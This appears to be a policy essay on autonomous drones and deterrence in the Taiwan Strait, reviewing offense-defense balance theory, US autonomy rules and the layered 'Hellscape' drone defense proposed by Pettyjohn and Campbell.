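# Autonomous defensive weapons and deterrence in the Taiwan Strait and other contested straits

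## Deterrence in the Taiwan Strait: the basic ideas

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the south-east coast of China. The People's Republic of China claims it as a province and has never ruled out taking it by force. An invading army would have to cross the Taiwan Strait, and American and Taiwanese planners hope to make that crossing the weak point of any invasion. They want to attack the fleet with large numbers of cheap aerial, surface and underwater drones, many of them able to find and hit ships even after Chinese jamming has cut the radio links to their operators. American commanders call the plan Hellscape. In February 2026, the Taiwanese government was proposing to buy more than 200,000 aerial drones and over 1,000 uncrewed surface vessels under a special defense budget running to 2033, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape'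 drone strategy for Taiwan*.

Supporters expect such an arsenal to persuade Chinese leaders that an invasion would fail. Critics fear that it could feed an arms race or help start an unintended war, and some doubt that it would change much either way.

### The strait and China's options

The strait is about 170 km wide for much of its length and narrows to about 130 km. A loaded transport making 15 knots needs roughly six hours to cross 170 km of open water. Mudflats line much of Taiwan's west coast and mountains drop to the sea in the east, so by the usual counts little more than a dozen beaches are fit for a large landing. Troops who got ashore would still need fuel, ammunition and food, nearly all of which would have to come by ship.

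Taiwan imports almost all of its energy and much of its food, so the sea that protects it from an army also makes it easy to cut off. China can therefore use force, or something close to force, without landing troops.

The mildest form of Chinese pressure on Taiwan is grey-zone coercion, which stays below the level of open war. David Sacks's *Paint it black*, a March 2026 essay for the Brookings Institution, describes near-daily incursions around Taiwan by aircraft, warships and drones of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA no longer respects the median line, an informal boundary down the middle of the strait that both sides observed for decades. In January 2026 it sent a military drone into Taiwan's territorial airspace for the first time. Taiwan scrambles jets and ships in response, which wears them out. It has pledged not to fire the first shot.

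In a quarantine, Chinese vessels would stop, inspect or divert ships bound for Taiwan and call it law enforcement. According to *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Beijing is expected to give this work to its coast guard, maritime safety agency and maritime militia, while navy destroyers and frigates stand farther out as a warning to foreigners. In a blockade, the navy itself would close the ports and sea lanes and be ready to fire on ships that tried to pass. The study finds that a blockade is China's most likely strategy, and that American leaders would probably hold back fully autonomous weapons during one for fear of escalation.

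China could also seize some of Taiwan's small outlying islands. The best known, Kinmen, is about 10 km from the Chinese port of Xiamen. The Center for a New American Security, the Washington think tank whose report prompted the Focus Taiwan article, sees such a seizure as a way to test foreign resolve without attempting a full landing.

A full invasion is the most violent option and the one Hellscape is meant for. The think tank expects Beijing to attempt it only if Chinese leaders have given up on peaceful unification and think that logistics, readiness and the deterrence of outside powers favor them. American officials often say that the PLA wants the capability to invade by 2027. According to the Belfer study, which plans around that date, an attack is more likely after 2027 than before. Preparations are visible, however. Sacks points to increasingly sophisticated amphibious exercises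 and to special barges with floating piers that would let an army unload without capturing a port.

China does not have to escalate through these options in order. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the region, warned in early 2025 that China was close to being able to use an exercise to hide preparations for a real attack.

Under its policy of strategic ambiguity, the United States deliberately neither promises to fight for Taiwan nor rules it out. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to supply the island with "arms of a defensive character" and to keep the capacity to resist force against it, but creates no duty to use that capacity. This policy forces Beijing to plan for American intervention and gives Taipei, which cannot count on it, a reason to avoid provocation. Sacks, who wants Washington to answer grey-zone pressure more firmly, admits that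 Taiwan might take more risks if it were sure of American support. Because American help might come late or not at all, Taiwan also needs weapons it can use alone, at least in the first days of a war.

### Denial and punishment

Deterring an attack means discouraging it by changing what the attacker expects to get from it. Deterrence by denial does this by making the attack likely to fail. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens to harm the attacker elsewhere, whether or not the attack succeeds.

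American policy on Taiwan now relies mainly on denial. The Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy, which Sacks quotes, promises to make clear that aggression "will fail and is therefore not worth attempting in the first place." Deterrence by punishment would instead involve measures such as financial sanctions, a cutoff of China's oil imports, or strikes on targets in China unconnected with the invasion.

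Denial and punishment can both inflict heavy losses, but in denial the losses fall on the invading force and help to defeat it. Sinking a troopship with a drone is denial, while using the same drone against an oil terminal near Shanghai would be punishment. Hellscape's backers want to deny China control of the air and sea and also to make its losses prohibitive, but the losses they have in mind are those of the invasion fleet.

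A threat to punish China is credible only if Beijing believes that someone would carry it out against a nuclear-armed country after Taiwan had fallen. Denial requires less resolve because the defender only has to fight the attacking force, but it works only against the kind of attack it was built to defeat. Anti-ship missiles and sea drones do little about a coast-guard cutter that inspects cargo, and a government that has promised not to shoot first can hardly fire them at one. Sacks therefore wants to add penalties, such as export controls, for grey-zone coercion, along with American deployments that would make an invasion harder.

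Both methods depend on what Chinese leaders believe, so a weak defense that they overrate may deter them better than a strong one that they underrate. Sacks attributes more than seventy years without full-scale war in the strait mainly to China's lack of confidence that it could take the island without unacceptable losses. That is plausible, but peace is weak evidence for any one cause. Chinese leaders may also have waited because they expected Taiwan to agree to a settlement, or because they wanted to focus on building the economy, and we can't observe what they would have done if Taiwan's defense had been weaker.

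Deterrence depends on belief, which creates a problem for new weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said she wanted Chinese leaders to weigh the risks every morning and conclude that "today is not the day." Yet the department kept secret which systems it had chosen and how it would use them. Secrecy makes it harder for the PLA to prepare countermeasures, but it also gives Chinese planners less reason to believe the weapons would work.

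### Three meanings of "stabilizing"

People who call a weapon stabilizing can mean that it makes a deliberate attack less likely, because a government considering war in calm conditions takes the weapon into account and decides not to attack. Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment are both meant to do this.

They can also mean that it improves crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains enough from striking first to want to do so in a crisis. Two governments that did not want war a month earlier could still start one if, once they feared that fighting was near, each would do much better by shooting first than by waiting.

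A third meaning, arms-race stability, concerns the years before any crisis. It exists when one side's weapons purchases do not push the other to match them.

A weapon can strengthen deterrence but weaken crisis stability or arms-race stability. Suppose Taiwan parks a battery of long-range anti-ship missiles in the open, within reach of Chinese rockets. The battery could sink a good part of an invasion fleet, which gives Beijing a reason not to send one. In a crisis, though, the PLA would have a strong motive to destroy the battery before it fired, and the battery's crews would have a strong motive to fire before they lost it. If Taiwan instead puts the same missiles on trucks hidden in tunnels, most of the crisis problem goes away, while the threat to the fleet remains. China may still respond by building more ships and interceptors, which would weaken arms-race stability.

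The Belfer study considers fully autonomous weapons necessary to the American defense of Taiwan, but it also expects the Replicator program to worsen the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The study adds that a race in autonomous weapons could favor Beijing, which has the larger drone industry and lower production costs. Such a race can also lead to preventive war, because a government that sees the balance turning against it may be tempted to strike before its odds get worse.

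Sacks openly trades one of these goods for the other. He wants the United States and its allies to accept "more near-term risk of escalation to preserve long-term deterrence." Whether this is wise depends on how a war would most likely start. Some extra risk in a crisis may be worth accepting if the main danger is a deliberate decision in Beijing to invade. It is harder to justify if Chinese leaders are unlikely to make that decision anyway, because preserving deterrence then brings less benefit.

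### From sea mines to weapons that choose targets

The easiest way to understand a weapon's autonomy is to ask who picks the target, and when. The sea mine is the oldest and crudest example. A crew lays it and leaves, and it explodes when a passing ship sets off its sensor. People decide where and when to lay the mine, but not which ship sets it off.

A person controls a remotely flown drone all the way to its target. The pilot of an FPV (first-person view) drone, a small attack craft with a camera in its nose, watches the video and steers the drone into the target. If the enemy jams the radio link, the pilot loses control of the drone.

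Terminal guidance partly fixes that weakness. The pilot selects a ship or vehicle on the screen, and onboard software tracks it and steers the last stretch. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article, cites early versions of the American Switchblade 600. These could keep chasing a target their operator had selected even after losing contact, though operators usually flew them until the final dive.

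The most autonomous weapons select their own targets. Israel's Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, searches an area for radar transmissions and dives on the source, with no operator choosing which radar to hit. This works because radars emit signals that the Harpy can detect. Recognizing a truck or a ship by its appearance is much harder. In February 2025 Russia deployed a drone, the V2U, that reportedly does something like this using onboard AI and no communications link. Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source because Ukraine is at war with Russia, calls the drone autonomous. The Belfer study, which covers events through December 2024, estimated that fully autonomous weapons with the range Taiwan's defense would need were at least five years away.

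Under the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." If an operator can watch such a weapon and stop it, it is "operator-supervised" but still autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The department classes terminal guidance as semi-autonomous. Writers often call these three types human out of the loop, on the loop and in the loop, respectively. Mines seem to fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive does not cover them.

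The department's example of a "specific target group" is a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, and it says that a general class of targets does not qualify. An officer who sends drones against one flotilla that scouts have just found is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while an officer who sends the same drones to attack any landing ship in a stretch of the strait is using an autonomous one. Just Security describes a harder case between these two, in which a swarm is sent to attack a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then attack the tanks one by one under the original order. The same problem would arise at sea, since ships under attack would also scatter.

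According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The Defense Department requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but a commander can meet this requirement by studying the situation and deciding to launch, after which the weapon may act alone. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they reach the troops, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for urgent military need.

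The department wrote the current text in January 2023 to replace one from 2012, and the research service still listed it as the latest in March 2026. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, so the definitions above are those of 2023.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate defense bill, finished in committee on June 10, that would write the human-judgment rule and the review process into law. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and stop their attacks. That requirement would be hard to meet with a drone built to keep fighting after jamming cuts its link. Limits set before launch, such as a time limit or a geographic boundary,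 might have to replace the operator's control.

### When a weapon is defensive

Hellscape's supporters call its weapons defensive, and the Taiwan Relations Act uses the same word for the arms that the United States supplies to Taiwan. Whether a weapon is defensive depends less on its design than one might expect.

A drone with a 50 km range, launched from Taiwan's west coast, can reach only ships that have already come most of the way across the strait. One with a 300 km range could hit the ports where an invasion fleet would load, as well as China's commercial harbors. Basing can have the same effect as range. If Taiwan moves the 50 km drone to Kinmen, or carries it across the strait on an uncrewed surface vessel, it can reach the Chinese coast. According to the Belfer study, one advantage of autonomous systems is that American commanders could more easily place them close to the mainland.

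Denial requires some of this reach. The Center for a New American Security wants long-range drones to hit Chinese ships well before they near Taiwan's shores, and Washington has already sold the island ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of about 300 km. Equipment that only protects can also support an attack. An invasion fleet, for example, would want as many guns for shooting down drones as it could carry.

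The Pentagon's exemption for defensive weapons also depends on how they will be used. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from senior review if the department intends them for local defense of bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and if they select equipment rather than people as targets. A ship's automatic gun qualifies wherever the ship is going. A drone that hunts transports in the middle of the strait would be hard to fit under the exemption, even though its purpose is to defend Taiwan.

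Deterrence depends partly on things an adversary cannot see. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly find and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril said in 2023 that operators still approve each strike. A Chinese planner can estimate a drone's range from its size and see roughly where Taiwan keeps it, but cannot see what orders it would fly under or whether a person would have to approve the strike.

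## Offense-defense balance theory and its predictions

The hope that cheap drones could keep the peace in the strait rests on offense-defense theory, an older body of work in political science which holds that war is more likely when conquest is easy. Stephen Van Evera, one of its main proponents, argues that when conquest is easy, states seize land because they can, or because a wider border seems safer. They also resist each other's gains more fiercely and benefit more from striking first. If drones make conquest harder, all of these pressures should ease.

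### Jervis and the security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the theory its classic form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He traced the security dilemma to the lack of a world government, which leaves each state to arm for its own protection. Before 1914, for example, Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its trade routes open, but such a fleet could also cut Germany off from its colonies and trade. When Germany built a powerful navy, British leaders saw it as preparation for an invasion, so the rivalry could grow even if neither country wanted war.

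Jervis argued that the security dilemma is weaker when the defense has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to hold territory than to destroy the other side's army and take it. It is also weaker when observers can tell a military built for attack from one built for defense. Each condition can hold or not, which gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack is easier | Defense is easier |
|---|---|---|
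| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous world. States that only want safety buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking may be the best way to protect themselves. | Arming still alarms others, but it protects the buyer more than it threatens them. Jervis thought most of history came closest to this. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and an aggressor's purchases give warning, but aggression may still succeed. | The safest world. Nobody needs offensive forces for protection, and anyone who buys them reveals an intention to attack. |

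Europe before the First World War resembled the most dangerous of Jervis's worlds because its leaders believed that attacking was easier than defending. The war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis thought the same countries could have lived in the safest world if they had understood the weapons they already had.

He also split the idea of advantage into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. The cost question matters most for arms races. Suppose 50 cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense. If one state adds $1 billion in arms, its rival can restore its safety with $500 million, the first state can answer that with $250 million, and the arms race slows to a stop.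 If it takes two dollars to offset one, each response is larger than the last. The question about striking first matters most in a crisis, and later theorists have mostly treated it separately.

Jervis expected water to help the defender, because an attacker can bring only a few troops across at a time and they are vulnerable on the way. In a world of self-sufficient islands, he wrote, modest shore defenses and a small army would be enough to repel an invasion. But Taiwan depends on shipping, as Britain did. Weapons that could keep its sea lanes open would need a longer reach than weapons that only cover its beaches, so they would look more threatening from the mainland.

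The theory is most reassuring when both states accept the existing borders. Between the world wars, Britain and France believed that defense had the advantage and took a relaxed view of German arms. Germany did not accept its position, so it spent its money on finding a way through their defenses. China does not accept Taiwan's separate status either. Taiwan could never conquer China, but protection from invasion makes it safer for Taiwan to refuse unification, and Beijing may object to that however short the range of Taiwan's weapons. Making weapons look defensive therefore does much less to calm a government that fears losing a claim than one that fears attack.

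### Measuring the balance

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) responded to critics who said that the theory had no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it. They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio favors the defender.

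An analyst who uses this ratio must first assume optimality, meaning that both sides use their forces as well as they can, so that one army's blunder doesn't count as a feature of the weapons. The analyst must also specify the attacker's territorial goal. Kinmen would cost Beijing far less to take than Taiwan's main island, so the same drones can produce a low ratio in one place and a high ratio in the other. The definition would need some change to cover a blockade, which takes no territory.

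To illustrate how the ratio changes, suppose hypothetically that a defender spends $1 billion on drones that cost $100,000 each. The attacker's fleet jams or shoots down most of them, so it takes 50 to stop one transport ship. The attacker must land 100 shiploads of troops to win, and each ship costs $20 million.

| | Drones bought | Ships stopped | Ships the attacker needs | Cost of the fleet | Balance |
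|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones cost $100,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 300 | $6 billion | 6 to 1 |
| Drones cost $50,000 | 20,000 | 400 | 500 | $10 billion | 10 to 1 |
| Drones cost $50,000, and the attacker spends $2 million more per ship on guns and jammers, so it takes 100 drones to stop one | 20,000 | 200 | 300 | $6.6 billion | 6.6 to 1 |

Halving the price of the drone moves the balance sharply toward the defender, but the ratio does not double, because the 100 ships that must get through cost as much as before. A fairly cheap countermeasure then cancels most of the gain. The ratio measures how much more the attacker must be able to spend than the defender. Even 10 to 1 does not guarantee that the defender wins, because an attacker with 15 times as much to spend could still afford the fleet.

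Jervis's article shows how easily analysts can overrate a cheap weapon. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, many concluded that $20,000 missiles had made $500,000 tanks a poor investment and that defense had regained the advantage. Closer study of the war cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to say whether conventional weapons then favored offense or defense.

### The dispute over technology

Under the theory, technology that makes armies more mobile usually helps the attacker, who has to advance, while technology that adds firepower helps the defender. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, tested such claims against railroads, the artillery and small-arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons. He accepted that a technology can occasionally favor one side, but concluded that leaders' beliefs about the technological balance have "little effect on the likelihood of war."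 Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, summarizes two further objections from Lieber's later work. An aggressive state can buy defensive-looking forces to deceive its neighbors, and a government can use defensive forces to attack when its aims change.

Drones illustrate the problem because they combine mobility with firepower. In March 2026 Iran struck Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia and damaged an American radar aircraft worth $270 million. Global Taiwan Institute's *A Cost Too High to Protect the Sky* (2026) cites the strike as a relatively cheap way to weaken American surveillance. China could try the same against the radars and aircraft that Taiwan would need to find an invasion fleet.

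Autonomous software is also hard to classify as offensive or defensive. In *Swords and Shields*, Zachary Kallenborn points out that militaries can add autonomy to almost any weapon, including both air defenses and the swarms that attack them. He gives some reasons it may favor the defender. Defensive weapons often don't need to move, which makes them cheaper, and defenders know the ground and can alter it to confuse the attacker's machines. That terrain advantage helps Taiwan on its beaches, but neither side can do much to alter the surroundings in the middle of the strait.

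Jervis conceded that most weapons can serve both attack and defense. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles, for example, covered its attack on Israel in 1973. He thought it enough to ask which use predominates. By that test, a short-range drone launched from Taiwan's west coast is mainly defensive. Lieber's finding about beliefs is a more serious challenge to Hellscape, which is supposed to work by changing what Chinese leaders believe. But leaders can ignore broad ideas about whether technology favors attack and still care greatly about whether a particular invasion would succeed.

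Blagden doubts that states can reliably signal peaceful intentions through the weapons they buy, but he also rejects the view that the offense-defense balance is trivial. He argues that a state's reasons for aggression are political and that the balance influences whether it acts on them. This fits Taiwan better than either older position, because Beijing's claim to the island has nothing to do with drones, but its estimate of the losses it would suffer in an invasion may depend heavily on them.

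Stephen Biddle, an American scholar of military operations, argued in a 2001 article and in his book *Military Power* (2004) that offense-defense theorists put too much weight on technology. He thinks force employment, meaning how armies use their troops and weapons, does more to decide battles. Skilled attackers disperse, use cover and suppress the defenders with fire while small units advance. Skilled defenders spread their positions in depth, hide them and keep reserves for a counterattack. In March 1918 the German army broke through British lines on a front where years of assaults had gained little, largely because it had changed its methods. In July 1944 a British armored attack near Caen stalled against a deep defense, despite having far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans.

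Biddle also doubted that anyone could measure the cost ratio. According to Blagden, Biddle preferred more concrete figures, such as the attacker's casualties per defender lost or per unit of territory taken.

Glaser and Kaufmann's requirement that both sides use their forces optimally is a partial answer, because it keeps skill out of the balance and treats it as a separate influence on who wins. But nobody has seen drones used optimally in a strait crossing. China last fought a large war in 1979, and Taiwan has never fought one with drones, so either side might fall well short of the best use of its forces. Biddle's argument therefore matters more for predicting the outcome of a war over Taiwan than for defining the balance. A billion dollars' worth of drones with badly trained crews could be much less effective than the table suggests.

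### How the balance changes with scale

In the first row of the table, a defender who spent $2 billion instead of $1 billion would stop 400 ships. The attacker would then need 500 ships costing $10 billion, and the balance would fall from 6:1 to 5:1 with the same drones. So a single ratio cannot describe a technology at every level of spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) built their analysis on this point in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They used a contest success function, a formula that gives an attack's expected success for any combination of the two sides' investments.

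Their model of an invasion has a front with several points where the attacker might break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates. In their example, the front has ten points, the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and neither side can usefully put more than one unit of force at any point. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker sends all of it to a point where the defender has only 0.1 units. Breaking through uses up 0.2 units, and the other 0.8 get past. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 get past, and with four, 0.8 do. With five, nothing gets past, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot usefully send more than one unit to any of them.

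In this model, growth in both sides' forces helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the Normandy landings of 1944 fit this pattern. The Allies deceived Germany into spreading its troops along the coast, but still suffered congestion on at least one beach. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany might have defended every beach where it thought a landing plausible. Taiwan has only a dozen or so suitable beaches, so it might be able to defend them all fairly early in such a buildup, provided its forces survive the opening bombardment.

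Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, 80% of the interceptors work, and every missile that gets through hits. Ten missiles would produce two hits, and 100 would produce 20. Hits grow in proportion to the number of missiles, even though the ship fires more interceptors. The ship is unlikely to be able to form a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. In the Taiwan Strait, the ships belong to the invader, so more missiles and interceptors on both sides would help Taiwan, the defender.

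Drones could reverse this. Defensive drones might hover around a fleet, coordinate closely and attack several targets in turn, so enough of them could cover every approach. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it plausible but far from certain that growing swarms would eventually favor the side protecting the target. If they do, continued spending on drones by both sides could end up protecting a Chinese fleet.

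Scholars also dispute whether every shift toward defense makes states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and then whether to attack. States do best when the defense has a large advantage, because deterring an attack then takes little military spending. As the offense gains, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so they do worst at an intermediate balance. In this model, drones that made conquest only somewhat harder could lead both sides to spend more on arms without reducing the risk of war enough to compensate.

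### Applying the theory to Taiwan

Cogan and Panda (2026), in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, judge drones in Taiwan's strategy by four indicators derived from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, territorial goals, optimality and force employment. They conclude that aerial drones can strengthen Taiwan's defense by raising an invader's losses, complicating its supply and making the outcome of a war harder to predict. The uncertainty may matter as much as the losses, because a Chinese planner who cannot tell whether 100 or 300 transports would be enough has to assemble the larger number or postpone.

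They make this advantage conditional on cost-effective purchases, production that can withstand disruption, changes in doctrine, and an ability to overcome the PLA's countermeasures. The first two conditions affect cost. Drones lose much of their advantage if Taiwan pays several times the Chinese price for them, or if the factories that make them stop when the ports close. The other two affect how well Taiwan would use its drones against an enemy that is also learning. Taiwan's geography helps most with the territorial indicator, at least if Beijing wants the whole island.

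Cogan and Panda call the balance in the strait dynamic because drones shorten the time each side needs to adapt. The width of the strait barely changes and a new class of warship takes years to build, but a new jammer or guidance program can change within months how many drones it takes to stop a ship. In the invented example above, the ratio rose from 6 to 1 to 10 to 1 and then fell most of the way back, with no change in geography. Cogan and Panda therefore put great weight on whether Taiwan can keep pace technologically as China expands its own drone forces. A balance that moves this quickly is also harder for Chinese leaders to judge, which could make them cautious or tempt them to act at a favorable moment.

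### Predictions that evidence could test

Offense-defense theory cannot be tested on a war over Taiwan, because none has happened, but its proponents and critics make different predictions about past wars.

1. If drones favor the defense, attackers should lose more people and vehicles for each square kilometer they take as drones spread, whichever army is attacking. If only one army becomes harder to push back, the likelier explanation is that army's skill or resources. Ukraine is the obvious test on land, and Air University's *Offense Versus Defense Dominance, Unmanned Systems, and Retrospective Lessons* lists as a research question whether the war marks a return to "overwhelming defense dominance."

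2. If Biddle is right, armies with similar drones should get very different results depending on how they use them, and well-prepared assaults should still break through now and then. A stalemate that holds for good and bad units alike would count against him.

3. If cheap weapons can deny the sea, they should keep much richer fleets out of narrow waters or make each passage very expensive. Warships that escort traffic through for months at a bearable cost would be evidence against this. Merchant ships are a weaker test, because a shipowner may turn back at a level of risk that an invading government would accept.

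4. If the balance is dynamic, the share of a given type of drone that reaches its target should fall within months of the enemy adapting, and recover only after the drone or its tactics change. Steady hit rates over several years would suggest that the advantage lies in the technology itself. A country that buys its drones years before it needs them has good reason to hope for steady rates.

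## The case that autonomous denial strengthens deterrence

China has the world's largest navy and thousands of missiles that can reach Taiwan, which could never afford to match either. Supporters of Hellscape argue that the island doesn't need to, because cheap autonomous weapons could stop enough ships in the narrow Taiwan Strait.

Kathleen Hicks made this argument for the Pentagon when she announced Replicator, and Admiral Paparo made it for the American forces he commands. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) developed the most detailed version in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, written for the Center for a New American Security. They want Taiwan to carry out the plan with its own forces.

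### The porcupine and the four rings

The idea is older than the drones. Taiwan once planned to meet a Chinese attack head-on, with better ships and aircraft than China's and with American support. China's military growth made that unrealistic. Pettyjohn and Campbell recount that in 2008 William Murray of the U.S. Naval War College urged Taiwan to become a porcupine, painful to attack even though it can't win a fight. China could easily find and destroy large, expensive weapons, so Murray wanted many small, mobile ones, such as anti-ship missiles and rocket launchers on trucks. Enough of them would survive the opening bombardment to meet the fleet.

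A year later the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, arranged such weapons into four rings. Long-range anti-ship missiles would thin out the fleet as it crossed, and dense minefields would slow the rest. Mobile teams with short-range missiles would then hit the landing craft on their final approach, and other troops would fire on the soldiers coming ashore.

Taiwan took up the approach in 2017, when Admiral Lee Hsi-min, then chief of the general staff, introduced the Overall Defense Concept. The plan was for the military to survive the first strike, fight the fleet close to shore and defeat the landing at the beach. Success meant preventing China from taking political control of the island, and no longer required destroying the enemy's forces completely.

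Pettyjohn and Campbell think Taiwan has followed through only halfheartedly. It is building eight submarines for about $16 billion, and in 2019 it moved to buy 66 new F-16 fighters for $8.1 billion, which leaves less for small weapons. Some small weapons are expensive too. The Harpoon, the American anti-ship missile Taiwan chose for its coastal launchers, costs about $1.4 million. Drones appeal to Pettyjohn and Campbell because Taiwan could field them in numbers it can't reach with missiles.

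### Replicator and the "unmanned hellscape"

Hicks announced Replicator at a defense technology conference in August 2023, with a deadline of 18 to 24 months. She meant it to offset China's main advantage, which she described as mass, meaning more ships, missiles and troops. In a speech the next week, summarized in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she said that cheap autonomous systems can "help a determined defender stop a larger aggressor from achieving its objectives."

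Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, recall in *Move Fast and Scale*, their later account of the program, that American commanders in the Pacific had already asked for systems of this kind. They put the cost at about $1 billion over two years and never thought that large numbers of cheap systems alone would defeat the PLA. They also saw deterrent value in announcing the aim and the deadline.

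Within days, Chinese state television ran a segment on Replicator that featured a hologram of Hicks, and later Chinese commentary called the program "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy." But state media would probably belittle it whether or not the PLA's planners were worried. The Washington Times (2025) reported a claim that the drone program had strengthened deterrence in two years as much as ordinary procurement would have in ten. Nobody has published evidence that would let outsiders check the claim.

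The word "hellscape" came from the same 2023 conference. Pettyjohn and Campbell credit it to Paparo, but according to Naval News' *Breaking Down the U.S. Navy’s ‘Hellscape’ in Detail*, Paparo's predecessor, Admiral John Aquilino, used it there first. Paparo made it widely known in June 2024, when he told the *Washington Post* that he wanted to turn the strait into "an unmanned hellscape" and make Chinese lives "utterly miserable for a month," giving the rest of the American force time to arrive.

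Paparo's plan is a delaying action. He thinks Beijing wants a "short, sharp war" that ends before other countries can respond, The Washington Times (2024) reported. To spoil that plan, drones would only have to hold up the Chinese fleet until American ships, submarines and aircraft had crossed the Pacific. Paparo doesn't expect small drones to do everything. In Brookings' *Six takeaways from Commander of US Indo-Pacific Command Admiral Samuel Paparo*, he points out that the Pacific is about 8,000 miles across and that a pocket drone with an hour's endurance "ain't going to do it."

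Pettyjohn and Campbell's approach relies more on drones and less on the United States. Unless American troops were already on the island, their drones would have to come from far away, and the extra range would make them more expensive and fewer in number. Taiwan can launch small, cheap drones from its own shore. Naval News suggests that Washington would probably have days or weeks of warning to move containers of drones into the region. But Paparo himself has warned that China could soon hide its preparations behind an exercise, so counting on that warning is risky. The label "hellscape" now covers Taiwanese plans as well. The Wall Street Journal's *See the Drone ‘Hellscape’ That Taiwan Hopes Will Stop China* (2026) describes a barrage of aerial, surface and underwater drones in a ring around the island.

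The American and Taiwanese versions also make different assumptions about communications. According to The War Zone's *Blind, See, Kill*, Aquilino wanted to be able to locate 1,000 targets in 24 hours precisely enough to shoot at them, with a network that gave every unit the same picture. Naval News likewise describes satellites and high-flying aircraft linking drones into one force. Pettyjohn and Campbell assume Chinese jamming and strikes will have broken most such links, and design the defense to work without them.

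### The four layers

Pettyjohn and Campbell expect Chinese ballistic missiles to overwhelm Taiwan's missile defenses quickly, so they recommend that its forces start by hiding, using shelters, decoys, camouflage and constant movement. The surviving forces would begin attacking when the Chinese fleet started to cross, and the attacks would grow denser as the ships came closer.

| Layer | Distance from the beach | Main weapons | Purpose |
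|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 80 to 40 km | Long-range one-way attack drones, explosive boats, armed underwater vehicles, anti-ship missiles | Damage ships, use up their interceptors and break up the formation |
| Middle | 40 to 5 km | Mines, attack drones with a range of 50 to 100 km | Slow the landing craft, force them into predictable lanes and hit them there |
| Final run | Last 5 km | FPV drones, small bomber drones, guided rockets, short-range missiles | Destroy landing craft within sight of the shore |
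| Beach | On shore | Small drones, mines, anti-tank missiles | Wreck craft as they unload and pin the troops at the water's edge |

The outer layer depends most on autonomy. The fleet would gather there behind fighters, warships, jammers and decoys, too far out to see from the beach. To hit a particular troopship, a drone would need a live track of that ship, and Taiwan could not count on having a link to send it. Finding the fleet as a whole is much easier. A high-flying drone or balloon over Taiwan, or small underwater vehicles that send short bursts of data, could report the fleet's rough position and heading. Crews would launch on that information, and each weapon would travel to the area, search with its own sensors and attack any ship it found.

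Most self-guiding drones in Ukraine use cameras and image-recognition software. Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that this would work at sea, and propose small radar seekers instead. Some underwater vehicles could be simpler. One might count passing ships and let the first few go to improve its chance of hitting something valuable.

Pettyjohn and Campbell accept that many of these weapons would go to waste on unimportant vessels. Weapons that attack any ship they find also endanger neutral ships still in the area.

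Most of the large amphibious ships would stop in the middle layer, flood their internal docks, and send out landing craft and hovercraft in a set order. These smaller craft carry guns and shoulder-fired missiles but lack the radars and long-range interceptors of the warships behind them. Heavy multirotor drones would lay mines in their path and replace any that the PLA cleared. Taiwan would need a new mine of 50 to 100 kg for this, because the mines in its current family weigh 600 to 1,000 kg. Salvos of 15 to 20 attack drones would then come from several directions while the craft picked their way through the mines.

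Chinese aircraft could defeat a drone defense by circling over Taiwan to look for launch crews. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite a RAND estimate that China could fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours. They want mobile anti-aircraft missiles that stay hidden with their radars off, fire when the drones need to launch, and then move. They also want missiles like Iran's 358, which can patrol an area of sky and make it dangerous to enter.

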